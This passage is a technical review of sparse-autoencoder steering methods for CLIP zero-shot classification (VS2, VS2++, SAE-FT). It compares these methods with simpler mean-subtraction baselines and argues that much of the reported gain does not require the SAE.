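Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of fixed correction in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*. They moved all image and class text embeddings towards each other along g, the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Apart from rescaling, this changes the score of class c by −α g·t_c, plus amounts that are equal for all classes. On ten datasets, small shifts raised accuracy on average, but the largest shift lowered it by 15.1 points. At that shift, CLIP gave a few labels far too often. The fixed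 term predicted which ones, as its value for each class had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images given that label.

Subtracting the whole average from the images and from the texts changed ViT-B/32's accuracy by between −4.2 points on flowers and +4.1 points on satellite images. So moving away from the average can raise accuracy as much as VS2 does, but it can also lower it.

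### The missing comparison

Showing that sparse features are responsible for the gain would require VS2 to outperform a version that subtracts the average without an SAE. *Visual Sparse Steering* does not include that version in its main results or appendices.

One of the reported baselines comes close, though. The amplified reconstruction is b + 1.5(x̂ − b) = 1.5(x̂ − b/3). Scaling a token has almost no effect on the label, so amplifying the features has nearly the same effect as subtracting a third of b from the reconstruction. That subtraction alone raised accuracy over the plain reconstruction in all six rows of the table, by 1.3 to 4.5 points.

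A published method already does the subtraction without an SAE. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, started from CLIP's contrastive training loss. They replaced all the mismatched images and texts in it with their averages, μ_x and μ_t, and simplified the result to

score = (x − ½μ_x)·(t − ½μ_t)

The term containing μ_t is the same for every class, so only the image half can change a label, apart from any later rescaling. With a perfect SAE and α = 1, VS2 also amounts to subtracting half the average b, because 2x − b = 2(x − ½b). Its best setting on CIFAR-100 was α = 1.05, which subtracts 51% of b.

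Four datasets appear in both sets of experiments. All figures are for ViT-B/32, and each VS2 result uses an SAE trained on the dataset being tested.

| Images | CLIP in the VS2 tests | Gain from VS2 | CLIP in Zhou and colleagues' tests | Gain from subtracting half the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | +3.5 | 63.9% | +1.6 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 51.8% | +3.0 | 56.1% | +1.8 |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 63.7% | +1.1 | 62.1% | +0.6 |
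| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 78.5% | +2.4 | 82.3% | +0.6 |

The subtraction achieved between a quarter and three fifths of VS2's gain. The comparison is loose because the starting accuracies differ, and because Chatzoudis and colleagues tried many strengths while Zhou and colleagues always subtracted half the average. Choosing the best strength also requires labelled images, although applying VS2 does not. The SAE may account for the remaining gain, but testing this would require running both methods on the same embeddings at the same strength. The subtraction also lowered accuracy on car models by 1.1 points.

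Other results in the VS2 appendices make it harder to credit particular features. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried 13 SAEs of different sizes on CIFAR-100, with between 64 and 512 active features, and accuracy stayed between 64.10% and 64.61%. Two of these SAEs reached 64.42% and 64.43% even though their steering vectors were very different, with an average cosine similarity of 0.14. If all the SAEs had the same offset and rebuilt the token well, their vectors would be nearly identical, so the offset b probably varies between SAEs and may not always be close to the average. Still, two different selections of important features would be unlikely to give the same accuracy.

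Chatzoudis and colleagues also reversed the sign of the active features, and CIFAR-100 accuracy fell to 0.06%. They concluded that the features are essential for classification. Guessing would give 1%, so the reversal had a systematic effect. Reversing the signs turns b + (x̂ − b) into b − (x̂ − b), which reflects the token through the average, so the right class tends to score lowest. Any dictionary that reconstructs the token well would give this result, even if people couldn't interpret its features.

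### Cost compared with prompt tuning

The practical alternatives to VS2 are other methods that adapt CLIP to each image without labels. One of them, test-time prompt tuning, makes dozens of altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it, and adjusts the words around the class names until CLIP's predictions for the copies agree. Chatzoudis and colleagues report that it takes 16.6 times as much computation per image as plain CLIP, because it has to compute gradients through the text encoder. VS2 adds less than 0.1% to plain CLIP's computation, though its SAE has to be trained beforehand.

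In Zhou and colleagues' tests, prompt tuning improved ViT-B/32 by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, slightly less than subtracting half the average did. On ImageNet, prompt tuning gained 2.5 points and subtraction gained 0.6. Subtraction takes as little compute as VS2 and needs no training. Zhou and colleagues estimated the averages from 100 unlabelled samples, and a variant of their method worked nearly as well with ten.

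### One SAE for several kinds of image

Training a new SAE for every dataset is inconvenient, and an engineer may not know in advance what images CLIP will receive. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore trained one shared SAE on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet, then used it on those three datasets and six others. Accuracy dropped substantially on some of them, from 24.9% to 18.6% on aircraft models and from 51.8% to 45.8% on scenes.

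The paper suggests that reconstruction error explains why the shared SAE helped on some datasets and hurt on others. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the SAE helped. It was 1.93 on CUB-200, where the SAE lowered accuracy by 2.95 points with ViT-B/32. An FVU above 1 means that the SAE reconstructs the tokens less accurately than always predicting their average would. The error term −αε is then larger than the useful part of the push. Birds did worst even though they were in the training mix, probably because they were a small part of it.

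The offset could also be to blame. For a shared SAE, b is close to the average of the mix, not of the aircraft photographs. If m is the average aircraft photograph, then

x − b = (x − m) + (m − b)

The part m − b is the same for every aircraft photograph, so VS2 adds a fixed shift towards whichever aircraft models happen to lie in that direction. This would happen even with a perfect SAE. If this offset is the main cause of the damage, replacing b with the average of a hundred unlabelled aircraft photographs should remove most of it, which would be easy to test.

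Chatzoudis and colleagues instead detect the failures with a gate that computes each image's FVU and skips the steering if it exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold without labels, at the 99th percentile of FVU on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images. The table shows the results for ViT-B/32.

| Images | Plain CLIP | SAE trained on these images | Shared SAE | Shared SAE with gate | Images steered |
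|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 51.8% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft models | 24.9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 51.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7.0% |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 63.7% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 22.7% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 31.6% | 34.7% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 85.5% |

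The gate prevents nearly all the damage, mostly by leaving unfamiliar images unsteered. On the six datasets that the SAE had not seen in training, gated steering beat plain CLIP by at most 0.6 points. Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that steering will help. The SAE rebuilt most of the satellite images well enough to pass the gate. Yet steering all of them lowered accuracy slightly, and a stricter threshold that steered only 54% of them lowered it further, to 30.4%.

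On Tiny-ImageNet, the shared SAE reached 59.73% accuracy without the gate and 58.64% with the most permissive gate, which skipped only 0.66% of the images. Skipping so few images can't change accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points, so the two results must come from different settings.

### Amplifying only the useful features

VS2 amplifies every active feature equally, including those for the sky or the background. Chatzoudis and colleagues wanted to know how much better it could do if it amplified only the features that matter for the label. Their second method, VS2++, looks for them in similar images:

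1. Find the 50 training images most similar to the test image, using DINOv2.
2. Put the neighbours with the most frequent label in one group and the others in another.
3. Average the SAE steering vectors in each group and subtract one average from the other.
4. Add the result to the test image's token.

In what Chatzoudis and colleagues call an upper bound, the groups come from the neighbours' true labels. This version raised accuracy by up to 21.44 points on CIFAR-100, 20.47 on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.08 on CUB-200. They conclude that the SAE contains the useful features and that the difficulty is selecting them.

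However, true labels bring in a lot of outside information. If DINOv2 finds 50 similar photographs and 40 of them are labelled "tiger", a method could label the test image without using CLIP's features. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested something close to this by mixing the test image's CLIP embedding with a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was highest when they gave the test image's own embedding no weight.

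The calculation for VS2 also applies here. Each group's average steering vector is (γ − 1) times the average of x̂ − b, and subtracting one group's vector from the other's cancels b. With a perfect SAE, the result is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average tokens. Chatzoudis and colleagues ran a nearly identical baseline without an SAE, using the difference between the groups' average CLIP embeddings. The table compares the two methods when CLIP's own predictions for the neighbours replace the true labels.

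| Images | Encoder | Plain CLIP | Without an SAE | VS2++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 64.0% | 79.0% | 79.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 56.6% | 74.1% | 72.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 61.1% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| CUB-200 | ViT-B/32 | 51.8% | 47.9% | 52.8% |
| CUB-200 | ViT-B/16 | 55.1% | 54.0% | 57.0% |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet needs neither true labels nor an SAE. On these datasets, VS2++ and the SAE-free method are within 0.2 points of each other in three of the four rows. In the fourth, Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, the SAE-free method leads by two points, and it also led there when both methods had the true labels. The SAE seems to help with birds, where VS2++ stayed above plain CLIP and the SAE-free method fell below it. This is the best evidence in the study that the SAE's dictionary adds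 accuracy beyond what the SAE-free method can provide.

Chatzoudis and colleagues expect the features that matter for reconstruction to differ somewhat from those that matter for the label, because an SAE learns only to rebuild activations. They tested this by adding a term to the SAE's training loss that pulls each image's features towards the average for its class. As they strengthened the term, CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.8%, while reconstruction got worse, with FVU rising from 0.34 to 0.57. The term uses the true class of every training image, so some of the improvement comes from that information. In another test, they steered each image along a vector built from examples of its true class and reached 97.5% on CIFAR-100, but choosing the vector this way reveals the correct label, much as Lim and colleagues' class-based masks do.

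### Fine-tuning with an SAE as a guide

Developers with labelled images can retrain the encoder itself, but this tends to damage what CLIP already does well. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3% on ImageNet and from 48.3% to 49.1% on sketches of the same classes. But it lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 71.3% on artistic renderings of the classes, and from 50.0% to 44.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel.

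Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the encoder's features drastically. In an SAE trained on the original model, only 19% of the original features were still active after fine-tuning, and the SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.22 to 1.28.

Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the usual training loss. If r is the image's representation, Δr is its change from the original model and Δf_j is the change in feature j, one penalty is

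‖Δr − (Δf_1 n_1 + Δf_2 n_2 + …)‖²

which discourages changes that the SAE's directions can't express. The other penalises any feature that was inactive on the image in the original model. Together they push the encoder to change the strength of the features already active on an image instead of adding new ones.

In one example, plain CLIP labelled a pirate ship "schooner", and a schooner feature was the most active, ahead of a pirate-ship feature. After SAE-FT, the pirate-ship feature was more active than the schooner feature, and the label was correct. But the training also changed the final classifier's weights, so the example doesn't show that the change in feature order corrected the label.

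Morelli and colleagues compared SAE-FT with a simple version that uses no SAE, a comparison that is missing for VS2. The SAE-free version penalises the squared size of Δr and ignores features. It reached 82.8% on ImageNet and averaged 64.5% on four altered versions of the dataset, against 82.9% and 64.6% for SAE-FT, a difference Morelli and colleagues call marginal. SAE-FT kept more of the original features, 78% against 67%, so its changes are easier to inspect.

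The gap was wider on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs of wildlife, where plain CLIP does badly and has more room to improve. On photographs from new locations, SAE-FT scored 38.1 and the simple penalty scored 34.7 on a measure that averages performance over the species. SAE-FT's result varied by 1.6 between training runs. On satellite images of land use, the two methods tied.
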